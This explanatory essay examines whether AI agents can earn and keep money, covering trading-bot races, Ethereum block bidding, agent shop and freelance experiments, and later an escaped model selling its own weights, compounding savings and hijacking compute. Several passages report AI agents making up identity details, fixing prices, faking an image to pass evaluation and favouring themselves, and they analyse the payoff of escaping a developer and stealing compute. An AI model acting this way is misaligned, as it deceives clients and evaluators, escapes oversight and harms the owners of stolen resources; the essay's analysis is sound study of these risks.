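Programs competed for money long before AI agents did. On stock exchanges they race to react to the same news, and on the Ethereum blockchain they bid for a place in the next batch of transactions. These programs are very good at what they do, so when they keep little of what they make, lack of skill is not the reason. AI agents have also tried to run shops and do freelance work, but many failed through mistakes that a better agent would avoid, so those failures are weaker evidence about who captures the returns.

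### Speed races on stock exchanges

Suppose a share trades at £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. For a few millionths of a second, some offers to sell at £10.00 remain. Trading programs race to buy at the old price, which economists call latency arbitrage, while the owners of those offers race to cancel them. Everyone sees the same news, so the fastest wins.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data leaves out failed orders, so it doesn't show who lost a race. The study used about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

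The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day. The winner typically beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, and races made up about 22 percent of trading volume. An average race was worth only about £2, but together they were worth about £60 million a year in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, or between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race.

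Six firms won 82 percent of the races. The same six accounted for 87 percent of the losses, so they were close rivals who took turns winning. In about 4 percent of races, small random delays inside the exchange let the slower message win.

The £60 million is what the firms win before paying for microwave links, custom hardware and engineers. If staying fast enough costs a firm £8 million a year, and equally fast firms win equally often, six firms would each collect £10 million and keep £2 million. That would attract a seventh, leaving each with about £8.6 million in revenue and £0.6 million in profit. An eighth would stay out because its entry would cut each firm's revenue to £7.5 million, below the £8 million cost. A market can therefore have very few firms even if none of them makes much profit.

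Some trading firms earn a lot, though. Aquilina and colleagues write that races generate billions of dollars a year in profits for a small number of trading firms and others involved, and they cite research showing that faster firms earn significantly more than slower ones. Jane Street, a trading firm that relies on much more than speed, made about $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024. Competition between programs doesn't always eliminate profit, but any profit left belongs to the firm's owners.

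Another difference from the $20 contract review is that the races cost investors money. In the contract review, competing agents cut their prices until customers had the whole gain. An exchange processes orders one at a time, so one program wins the £2 even if all of them are identical, and the firms compete by spending money on speed. Anyone who posts an offer charges investors a little extra to cover the risk of losing a race. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly the gap between investors' buying and selling prices, by 17 percent.

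### Exchanges charge for speed

Stock exchanges sell the trading firms some of what they need to win. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) found that US exchanges earn very little from trading itself. The average fee is $0.0001 per share for each side of the trade, or 0.0001 percent of a $100 share. The app stores and marketplaces in the previous section charge many thousands of times more in percentage terms.

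The difference comes from how easily traders can switch. A share is the same wherever it trades, and US rules stop an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange offers. Traders can therefore treat all the exchanges as a single market, and an exchange that raised its fee would lose the trade.

Speed is different because it is specific to each exchange. A firm that wants to trade faster than others on Nasdaq has to put its servers beside Nasdaq's and buy Nasdaq's fastest data feed, and no other exchange can sell it either one. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main US exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from these services in 2015, several times their revenue from trading fees. At an assumed growth rate of 10 percent a year, revenue from these services would have reached $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion by 2022.

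These sums can't show what share of the prize the exchanges take, because they cover only the United States and because customers who never race also buy the data. But they show that a marketplace can have considerable power over programs that need something only it can provide, even when it has almost no power over ordinary traders.

An exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a tiny fraction of a second and processing them together, so that firms compete on price rather than speed. In Budish and colleagues' model, the first exchange to do this would attract all the trading and could charge a higher fee. Once a second exchange copied it, competition would push the fees back to zero and neither would earn anything from speed. Established exchanges, which set their own rules for processing orders, therefore prefer to keep the rules that let them collect rent from the races.

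### Bidding for a place in an Ethereum block

Ethereum is a blockchain that adds a batch of transactions, called a block, every 12 seconds. The order of transactions within a block can decide who makes money. Suppose a token costs $100 on one of Ethereum's automated exchanges and $101 on another. A bot that buys 1,000 tokens on the first and sells them on the second makes $1,000, ignoring the trades' effect on prices, but only if no other bot makes the same trades first.

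The operators of these bots, known as searchers, offer to pay for a favorable position. Companies called builders assemble transactions into a block and make their own offer to a validator, the participant whose turn it is to approve the next block. The validator normally picks the highest offer.

If two bots find the same opportunity to make $1,000 on Ethereum, one might offer $100 to have its transaction processed first, and the other $200. The bidding can continue until the winner offers nearly the full $1,000. According to Ethereum's developer documentation, bot operators may have to pay the validator 90 percent or more of their revenue on highly competitive opportunities such as arbitrage between exchanges. At 90 percent, the operator keeps $100 of the $1,000 before paying for the bot.

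Builders keep some of the money if they have transactions that their rivals lack. If a builder's block is worth $1,200 and its rivals' blocks are worth $1,000, the builder can offer the validator slightly more than $1,000 and keep almost $200. If every builder has the same transactions, nearly all the money reaches the validator. But anyone who deposits 32 ether (Ethereum's currency) can become a validator, and new validators share the income with existing ones. So the validators' gain tends toward an ordinary return on the ether they tie up.

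This market is probably the closest test of the economic argument about unowned agents. The bot needs no name or bank account. It barely needs capital, because some lending programs will lend to anyone who repays within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender loses nothing. The bot's trades are public, so rivals can copy its methods. A place in the block is the only thing it can't supply itself, and most of the money goes to those who control that.

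Bots keep more when the trade requires assets that are harder to get. Some searchers trade between Ethereum and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges, which requires a funded account at the exchange. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that 19 major searchers extracted $233.8 million this way between August 2023 and March 2025, and three of them captured about three quarters of it. Part of the total went to builders and validators, and the searchers' profits depended on how closely they were integrated with a builder. A bot without a funded account or ties to a builder would have trouble entering this trade.

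### The break-even condition in dollars

Trading bots do a narrow job very cheaply. A general AI agent has more kinds of cost, and it meets the break-even condition only if its expected revenue covers all of them. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention that the model MiniMax M2.5 can cost about $1 an hour to run. The table combines the $200 in earnings and the $1 hourly cost with assumed amounts for the other costs.

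| Cost | Running all week | Running 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model, at $1 an hour | $168 | $40 |
| Paid search, data and other outside tools | $10 | $10 |
| A server and storage | $10 | $10 |
| Fees on cryptocurrency payments | $2 | $2 |
| Failed attempts, at a tenth of the model's cost | $17 | $4 |
| Total | $207 | $66 |
| Left from $200 | −$7 | $134 |

The choice of model greatly affects costs. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of OpenAI's model at just under $6 an hour, so 40 hours would cost almost $240 before other bills. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. If a blog post takes 5,000 tokens of reading and 1,500 of writing, it costs 10 cents, the same amount each of the 2,000 posts earned.

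The $134 surplus with the cheaper model would not last long if others could see it. If nine other people started the same kind of agent and the number of readers stayed the same, each agent would earn about $20 a week and spend $66, even though none had become worse at writing blog posts.

### Agents that start with nothing

The blog example assumes that the agent has an account on a platform that pays it for attracting readers. *Asking agents to make money to survive*, by paraschopra, tested an agent without one. The agent had to earn money on the internet with a computer, an email address and an empty Bitcoin wallet. It would get a million more tokens for every $100 it deposited, and would "die" if it ran out of tokens. To avoid harming anyone, paraschopra had a second language model invent the replies from websites and email.

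In the two main runs, neither agent earned anything. One had only 10,000 tokens and used many of them reasoning about its budget. The other, which had a million, opened an account on a site that pays tips in Bitcoin, transcribed five images for a possible $10, and applied for a $120 spreadsheet job. Nobody had approved the work when the run ended after 50 turns. When a work platform asked for its real name and address, the agent made them up.

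Two runs in an invented internet prove very little, especially since both agents suspected a simulation. But the second agent did encounter the identity checks and slow approvals that an unowned agent would probably face. It also paid $100 per million tokens, two and a half times Fable 5.2's price for writing.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, put groups of six identical agents in simulated worlds where they needed "energy" to stay alive. Each agent started with 38 units and used 3 a day, plus 0.08 for every call to its model. The agents could gain more by solving three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units.

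Across the 12 worlds in the main experiment, the agents earned 944 units and were charged about 3,800. They covered only a quarter of their costs and mostly lived off what they had started with. Six agents together used about 29 units a day, and the day's puzzles were worth 70, so they could all have survived by solving most of the puzzles and sharing the rewards. They solved only 62 puzzles in total, so competition for work was not the main cause of the shortfall.

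In half of these worlds, the agents elected one agent to act somewhat like a platform, deciding who could attempt each puzzle. In the other half, they also elected an agent, but the system assigned puzzles at random. Giving the elected agent real control increased inequality in energy. Those agents assigned more of the work to themselves, although they were no more capable than the others.

### Vending machines, simulated and real

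In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets the prices. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,218 in money and stock, compared with $844 for the one human who took the test. But every model had some runs that failed, for instance because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive.

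The $2,218 doesn't include the cost of the model. A run used more than 20 million tokens, which would cost at least $160 at Fable 5.2's prices. The agent would still have made a comfortable profit, but it was the only seller. Andon Labs later built a version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can undercut each other. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Such an agreement protects their margins only while nobody else can install a machine with lower prices next to theirs.

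In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude ran a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

Most of the loss came from bad decisions that a more capable agent could have avoided. Claude bought metal cubes that employees had asked for as a joke and sold them for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked.

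One mistake was more relevant to the economic argument. Claude charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could get free from a nearby fridge, so it could not earn a margin on the drink however well it bargained with suppliers.

Newer models and stricter procedures helped. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that the expanded project, which by then included shops in New York and London, had mostly eliminated weeks with negative margins. But that same month, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that its journalists had persuaded an AI-run vending machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, at a loss of hundreds of dollars.

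In the office shop, Claude owned none of the assets. Anthropic provided the premises, the model and most of the customers, who were its own employees. Andon Labs restocked the shop and charged it by the hour. Any profit would have belonged to the companies. A shop that breaks even on these terms would still have to earn much more to support an unowned agent, which would have to pay rent and buy its own computing time.

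### Freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is a better measure of whether agents can do work that people pay for. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, it contains 240 projects from experienced freelancers on the job site Upwork, including animation, architecture, audio and data analysis. The freelancers charged an average of $632.60 per project, though half of the projects cost $200 or less. An agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the projects.

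In 2025 the failures were plainly due to a lack of skill. Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6 percent of the failed projects and missing or incomplete work in 35.7 percent. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a success rate of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. The latest score, 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, comes from Anthropic's November comparison, as cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent in the same comparison.

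Agents don't receive any money for these projects. The "dollars earned" figure that Scale Labs publishes is the sum of what the human freelancers charged. Those freelancers had already found the clients, and the benchmark's makers pay for the computing and supply the software. The benchmark also excludes work that requires dealing directly with a client, so agents avoid much of the work of selling.

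The scores still give a rough estimate of when an agent would start to make money. The makers cap what an agent may spend on each project, and dividing the cap by the success rate gives the most it would spend per accepted project. No cap is available for Fable 5.2, so the table uses Fable 5's.

| Agent | Success rate | Spending cap | Average revenue per attempt at human prices | Cost per accepted project |
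|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | $30 | $16 | $1,200 |
| Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 | $600 |
| Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 | $949 |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | $150 (assumed) | $261 | $363 |

These figures hold only if an agent spends up to the cap and succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. The second condition is plausible, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall on projects that had taken people longer. By these figures, Fable 5 was the more capable model in July, but Opus 4.8 was cheaper per accepted project and could have barely covered its costs at the freelancers' prices.

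Someone also has to find out which attempts are good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of earlier AI models. It then passed 18.8 percent of the projects by Opus 4.8, a newer model, while human evaluators accepted 8.3 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model it hadn't built properly. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

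If a person spends an hour checking each attempt at $40 an hour, the cost of an accepted project rises to about $1,080 for Opus 4.8 and $460 for Fable 5.2. The more reliable model is now cheaper per accepted project because its owner pays for fewer failed attempts and fewer hours of checking. An agent that skips the checking saves that money but sends most clients work they would reject.

Skill still limits what agents can earn. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI and found that none met its standard for an employee. But at 41.3 percent, an agent paid the average freelancer's price would make about $170 per accepted project after the cost of checking, so there is now a margin for competition to remove.

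Anyone can rent Fable 5.2 on the same terms, so an agent charging $633 would lose the job to one charging $550, and the price would keep falling until it reached the break-even point of about $460. If success rates then rose to 80 percent at the same cost per attempt, the price would fall to about $240. Clients would benefit from the improvement through lower prices, while the agents would still only break even.

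## Can an agent keep a rent by being better than its competitors, or by saving?

Anyone can rent Fable 5.2, so an agent that runs on it has no lasting advantage over other agents. But only Anthropic has the model's weights. If a copy of a leading model escaped from its developer, it would have a scarce asset, its own weights, and so might earn much more than it costs to run.

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, made this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. In their example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training an AI called Alice, which copies itself onto the internet. In a common version of the story, the copy outgrows Alpha because it avoids the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI do what its developer wants. Xu and Shulman doubted this because Alpha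 would start with 100 to 1,000,000 times more resources than the copy.

Xu and Shulman compared Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. The fund has 10,000 times as much money, but its value also depends on its trading strategies, which the employee knows. They suggested that such an employee carries something closer to 10 percent of the fund's wealth, or about $100 billion, than to 0.01 percent. The employee could try to sell that knowledge to another fund, just as Alice could sell its weights to Beta, a company that wants to compete with Alpha.

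### What the weights might sell for

Xu and Shulman use three steps to estimate what the weights are worth to Beta. A monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, or $1 trillion to $3 trillion. Competition between Alpha and Beta cuts the available profit in half. Beta then gets 10 to 50 percent of the market.

*value to Beta = monopoly value × profit left after competition × Beta's market share*

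The low end is $1 trillion × 0.5 × 0.1 = $50 billion, which matches the post. The high end is $3 trillion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $750 billion, but the post gives $1.5 trillion, apparently because it leaves out one of the 0.5 factors.

The post links training costs to the value of the market using an argument from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker one, and earned "6 months of absurd profits". Investors who expect such profits bid up the price of researchers and servers until a powerful model returns perhaps 3 times its cost, but not 30 times. If AGI eventually does most work, the market for it would be a moderate fraction of the world's wealth, and the weights would be worth a sizable part of that.

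These figures are the most Beta should be willing to pay, and Alice might get much less. Once Beta has the weights, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows and no longer needs Alice. Beta would also worry that Alice might sell the same weights to a third company.

### Would two sellers leave any profit?

Ben Pace objected in a comment on the post that a second seller can cut profits by much more than half, because the two can undercut each other until the price reaches the cost of production. The same calculation would give $10 billion to $150 billion if only a tenth of the monopoly profit remained, and Beta would pay nothing if none did. Mark Xu, who wrote the post from interviews with Carl Shulman, replied that in theory the price should fall to the cost of producing one more unit, which is very low for software. Xu had looked briefly for data on what happens in practice and found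 none.

Alpha might pay Alice not to sell, since Alpha could lose its whole monopoly. But Alice would have trouble making a credible promise, because any copy of Alice could sell the weights later.

In a 2024 lawsuit that resembles the hedge-fund analogy, the trading firm Jane Street sued the hedge fund Millennium Management and two traders who had left for it, alleging that they took a secret strategy for trading options in India. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the strategy had made Jane Street $1 billion in 2023. According to Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024), Jane Street said its profits from the strategy fell by 50 percent in March 2024, and that only a competitor using the same strategy could explain the drop. The drop happens to match the halving that Xu and Shulman assumed.

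Jane Street put its losses at more than $150 million. One of the traders, Douglas Schadewald, denied using the firm's secrets and said the pair had made about $4 million for Millennium by mid-April. If both figures were right and the pair did cause the losses, competition destroyed far more profit than Millennium gained. But Schadewald blamed Jane Street's own risk-taking, and Millennium later pointed out that Jane Street had made record profits in India since the two left. The firms settled in December 2024 without a ruling.

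The case also illustrates why knowledge alone may not earn much. The traders needed Millennium's capital, and Millennium limited how much of it they could lose in a day.

### Are "resources" the right measure?

Other commenters objected to comparing Alice and Alpha by their resources at all. Donald Hobson argued that a company can nominally control money that benefits someone else, and that a much poorer opponent can rob or sabotage it. Power might also depend on inventing some technology first, which could take only insight and ordinary lab equipment.

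Daniel Kokotajlo compared Alice to Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered large territories with few men. He added that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work or secretly undermine the company, and that Alpha might be unable to fix this with any amount of money. The escaped copy would be free of legal and ethical restrictions, though Alpha could more easily call on the government to use force.

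These arguments are mostly about who would win a conflict, and they are good reasons not to assume an agent is harmless because it is poor. They have less bearing on what it could earn through trade, which dollars measure reasonably well. The exception is Kokotajlo's point about the copy inside Alpha. If Alpha couldn't get its own copy to work, the escaped copy would have less competition and could charge more.

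### Thirteen years or 189?

Before considering the trading strategies, Xu and Shulman calculated how long the employee would need to catch up with the fund through growth alone. They wrote that it would take 13 years with a "2x higher yearly growth rate", but a commenter called Hoagy calculated 189 years.

The post's answer is correct if the employee's money doubles *relative to the fund's* every year. Closing a 10,000-fold gap takes a little over 13 doublings. If the fund turns each dollar into $1.05 in a year, the employee has to turn each dollar into $2.10.

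Hoagy assumed that the employee earns twice the fund's percentage return, for example 10 percent when the fund earns 5. The formula in the comment, ln(10,000)/ln(1.05), gives 189 years. It treats the gap as closing by 5 percent a year, but 1.10/1.05 is only about 1.048, so the answer should be 198 years.

| Fund's growth per year | Employee's growth per year | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 110% | 13 |
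| 20% | 40% | 60 |
| 5% | 10% | 198 |

Hoagy's reading is more natural for a fund, and it implies that the employee would probably die first. Hoagy added that a fund can grow much faster by attracting other people's money, as BlackRock has, though most of the return on that money belongs to the investors.

### How long does a lead last?

An escaped model stops being scarce once anyone can download something equally good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each major open-weight model and that of the first publicly available proprietary model with the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

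Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer for some skills, including cybersecurity (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*).

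The lag also appears to be shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that in each new era, open models took about half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first leading model. In the era of models built for step-by-step reasoning, which began in 2024, they took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Part of the reason is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

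Benchmarks probably make the lead look shorter than it is for paying customers, because developers can train models on tasks that resemble a public test. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 in their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Brand, location and pricing must explain some of that difference, but its size suggests a lead of a few months can be worth a lot.

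An escaped copy would be better than the open-weight models, but its developer would have the same weights and could sell access to them. The copy would have no equally good competitor only if it escaped before the developer released the model. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. An agent that escaped on the day training ended could therefore have a few months without an equally good competitor, then several more in which the developer was its only one.

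The developer can also renew its lead by releasing a new model, which an escaped copy can't do. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while a task becomes very cheap once an open model can do it. To keep earning a rent in that market, an escaped copy would have to move on to the new tasks without the new model.

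### Margin, volume and months

The value of a temporary lead depends on three things:

*quasi-rent = profit per job × jobs per month × months of lead*

At the 70 percent gross margin cited earlier for Anthropic, agents that rent the model pay $6.67 for work that uses $2 of compute. An agent with its own copy of the weights pays only for the compute, so it can charge $6 and keep $4. If the lead lasts four months and each job takes one GPU-hour, its total gain depends on how many GPUs it can rent:

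| GPUs | Jobs per month | Gain over four months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 5,100 | about $82,000 |
| 100 | 73,000 | about $1.2 million |
| 1,000,000 | 730 million | about $11.7 billion |

An agent with $10,000 could rent about seven GPUs for its first month. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic probably had the computing power of more than a million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. An agent with 100 GPUs would be in the position of Xu and Shulman's employee, with a ten-thousandth of the developer's capacity. The last row is probably too high, because a developer would have to lower its price to sell that many jobs.

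The agent would probably keep less than $4 a job, because it would have to rent compute by the hour or month. Even Anthropic pays extra for that. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's securities filing, which says its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If the agent paid $3 an hour instead of $2, its profit would fall to $3 a job.

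The developer could also cut its price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million.

OpenAI's GPT-5 lost its lead quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably surpassed the base model within three months. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that while GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship, the company's revenue from all its products was about $1.5 billion a month, with a gross margin of about 30 percent. Over four months, that is about $2 billion in gross profit, which didn't cover even the $5 billion or so that OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before the launch. The paper compares leading models to infrastructure that rapidly loses its value.

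An escaped copy wouldn't have to recover the $5 billion its developer has already spent, so it could make money from a lead that was unprofitable for the developer. Applying Xu and Shulman's method to the $2 billion, with half of the profit surviving and Beta getting 10 to 50 percent of the market, gives $100 million to $500 million. This overstates what the weights contributed, because OpenAI also needed its brand and its hundreds of millions of users to earn the $2 billion. The market has grown since, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. At a 70 percent gross margin, the same calculation for a four-month lead gives $800 million to $4 billion.

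Even a small part of these amounts would be far more than an agent needs to stay online, so the weights of a leading model are an exception to the zero-surplus result. The exception applies only to an agent that holds weights its competitors lack and can sell or use them before the lead ends. It does not cover an agent running on a model that anyone can download.

Maintaining a lead for longer is expensive. In the third quarter, Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue. Those expenses include research on future models, so running its existing ones may still be profitable. Excluding stock-based pay and donation charges, its operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the second quarter. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies, so owners of compute receive a large share of what the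 leading models earn. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

### How quickly could an agent save a billion dollars?

An agent with a small surplus might still get rich by reinvesting it. Suppose it starts with $10,000, spends everything it has each month on compute and other costs, and earns that money back with a profit. If *m* is the profit as a fraction of what it spent, its money grows by a factor of 1 + *m* each month. To reach $1 billion, it has to grow 100,000-fold:

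*months needed = ln(100,000) / ln(1 + m)*

| Monthly profit on spending | Months to reach $1 billion | Savings after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | $10,000 |
| 1% | 1,157 (96 years) | about $10,400 |
| 5% | 236 (20 years) | about $12,200 |
| 20% | 63 (5 years) | about $20,700 |
| 50% | 28 (2 years and 4 months) | about $50,600 |

An agent whose customers pay immediately could reinvest more often. If it made 5 percent a week instead of 5 percent a month, it would reach $1 billion in about four and a half years.

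Even at a return of 50 percent a month, the agent would need its advantage to last 28 months to turn $10,000 into $1 billion, about seven times as long as the average lag of open-weight models. To do it within a four-month lead, it would have to multiply its money almost 18-fold each month. An agent that had already sold its weights for $100 million would need only a 10-fold increase, which takes less than six months at 50 percent a month.

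The table also assumes that the agent can earn the same percentage on $500 million as on $10,000, which is unlikely. In the contract-review example, even a sole supplier can make at most $9,025 an hour, or about $6.6 million a month. Once the agent reaches that maximum, investing more in the market would reduce its profit, so its savings would grow by a fixed amount each month instead of a fixed percentage. Reaching $1 billion would take more than 12 years.

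The agent could enter other markets, but it would need many of them. In the last month at a 50 percent margin, it would have to turn $667 million into $1 billion, which requires the maximum profit from about 50 markets of that size. At $2 an hour, $667 million rents about 457,000 GPUs for a month, but that many may not be available, and trying to rent them all would push up the price. A larger business would also be more visible, and customers who can see an agent earning a 50 percent margin have a reason to look for a cheaper one. Trading strategies have a similar limit, because large trades move the price against the trader.

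### What changes when the agent owns assets

An agent could use its savings to buy something that others have to rent. Suppose it turns $10,000 into about $76,000 by making 50 percent a month for five months, and then its lead ends. It can then buy a B200 for $59,000, the price estimated earlier. The machine rents for $8.92 an hour and costs about $2 an hour to run, so it nets about $5,000 a month.

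An agent that owns its machine no longer has to be better than its competitors. If it does ordinary work at a price that would only just cover another agent's machine rental, it still keeps the $6.92 an hour that the other agent would pay a GPU owner. Like Ricardo's farmer who owns his field, it earns this money as an owner, since it would receive the same amount by renting the machine to another agent and doing no work.

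The $5,000 a month is partly a quasi-rent, which will shrink if new data centers lower rental prices. The agent could then expect about the same return on its machine as other investors get on theirs. If that were 5 percent a year, $1 million of assets would bring in $50,000 a year as long as the agent replaced what wore out. So saving can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting income, though perhaps a small one.

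Earning the same return as everyone else doesn't increase an agent's share of total wealth. If all owners make 5 percent a year and reinvest it, an agent with 0.01 percent of the wealth will still have 0.01 percent in a century. To gain on them, it has to earn more or spend less. Suppose human owners spend part of their income, so that their wealth grows by 2 percent a year, while the agent reinvests its full 5 percent. Its wealth relative to theirs would double about every 24 years, and a 10,000-fold gap would take about 318 years to close.

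That assumes the agent can keep what it owns, which is doubtful without legal rights. At the 2 percent monthly risk of capture used earlier, its expected loss would be more than 20 percent a year, about four times what its assets earn.

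## Does stealing compute, money or accounts change the answer?

An agent that can't protect its own property might hijack someone else's, using their compute, money, accounts or identity without permission. Hijacking removes the cost that keeps the contract-reviewing agents poor. Once competition has pushed the price of a review down to $2, an agent on a rented GPU pays the whole $2 to the machine's owner, while an agent on a hijacked GPU charges the same price and keeps the money.

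A few thieves with no costs don't lower the price. If 100 of the 1,900 agents run on hijacked machines, customers still need the other 1,800, which can't work for less than $2. When GPUs are scarce and an hour costs $20, each hour on a hijacked GPU is worth $20 to the thief. In both cases the thief collects money that would otherwise have paid for the machine, including any rent its owner would have earned.

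### What a stolen asset is worth

Owners cancel access when they notice a theft, so a thief can't count on next month's income. The value of an income that may stop on any day is roughly

*value = daily yield / (daily discount rate + daily chance of loss)*

The discount rate is how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a day later. At 10 percent a year, it is about 0.026 percent a day. The table shows the value of hijacked machines that yield $1,000 a day.

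| Daily chance of loss | Average time until loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | about $793,000 |
| 1% | 100 days | about $97,000 |
| 5% | 20 days | about $20,000 |
| 20% | 5 days | about $5,000 |

A secure owner who collects $1,000 a day for three years grosses about $1.1 million, 55 times what a thief can expect at a 5 percent daily risk. The difference in profit is smaller because the owner has to pay for the machines. Five B200s would bring in a little over $1,000 a day at Ornn's December price. At the $59,000 estimated earlier for each machine and $2 an hour to run it, they would cost about $558,000 over three years. If rental prices hold, the owner is left with about $540,000, still 27 times what the thief can expect.

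An AI agent that steals compute can replace the machines it loses, but it has to keep finding new victims. If each machine has a 5 percent chance of being lost on any given day, the agent must hijack about five new ones a day to keep 100 running.

A thief may also lose a hijacked account before the money arrives. Suppose a marketplace holds each payment for 14 days. If the thief has a 5 percent chance of losing the account each day, there is a 49 percent chance of keeping it long enough to be paid, so the thief collects only about half of the earnings. An owner who willingly lends an account charges a fee but has less reason to cancel the account.

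In March 2026, outside attackers began using model credits that belonged to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR (2026) reported that the attackers used about $600,000 worth over three weeks, close to the 20-day average in the table. The AI developer had given METR the credits for free. METR has since added spending alerts where it can. If an alert had stopped the attackers after two days, they would have used about $57,000 worth at the same average rate.

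### Mining on other people's machines

Mining a cryptocurrency means doing computations for a blockchain in exchange for newly issued currency. Mining requires no customers or legal identity, so it suits a thief that has compute and little else.

Stealing compute can also waste most of its value. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* traced more than $8,100 of mined cryptocurrency to a gang called TeamTNT. The cloud customers whose machines the gang used received bills for more than $430,000, or about $53 for every dollar mined. Renting the machines at that price would have lost money, but a gang that pays nothing for them can make a profit.

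Unless the cloud companies forgave the bills, their customers paid them the $430,000. The owners of the compute would then have earned far more from the theft than the thieves did.

An agent could probably find a better use for a hijacked machine than mining cryptocurrency. An hour of GPU time that rents for $2 produces a contract review worth $2, compared with about 4 cents from mining at Sysdig's ratio. That ratio is from 2022 and depends on the cryptocurrency's price and the type of machine. But selling reviews requires customers and a way to get paid, so the agent again faces identity checks and commissions.

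The security company Trend Micro explains that mining normally has thin margins because machines and power use up most of the income. Hijackers shift those costs to the victim, so even a few hours of mining can be profitable. Trend Micro also describes gangs fighting each other for every hour on the same machines. A rival that takes over a machine ends the first gang's income from it, just as the owner would by taking it back. If owners and rivals each add 5 percentage points to the daily chance of loss, the $20,000 falls to about $10,000.

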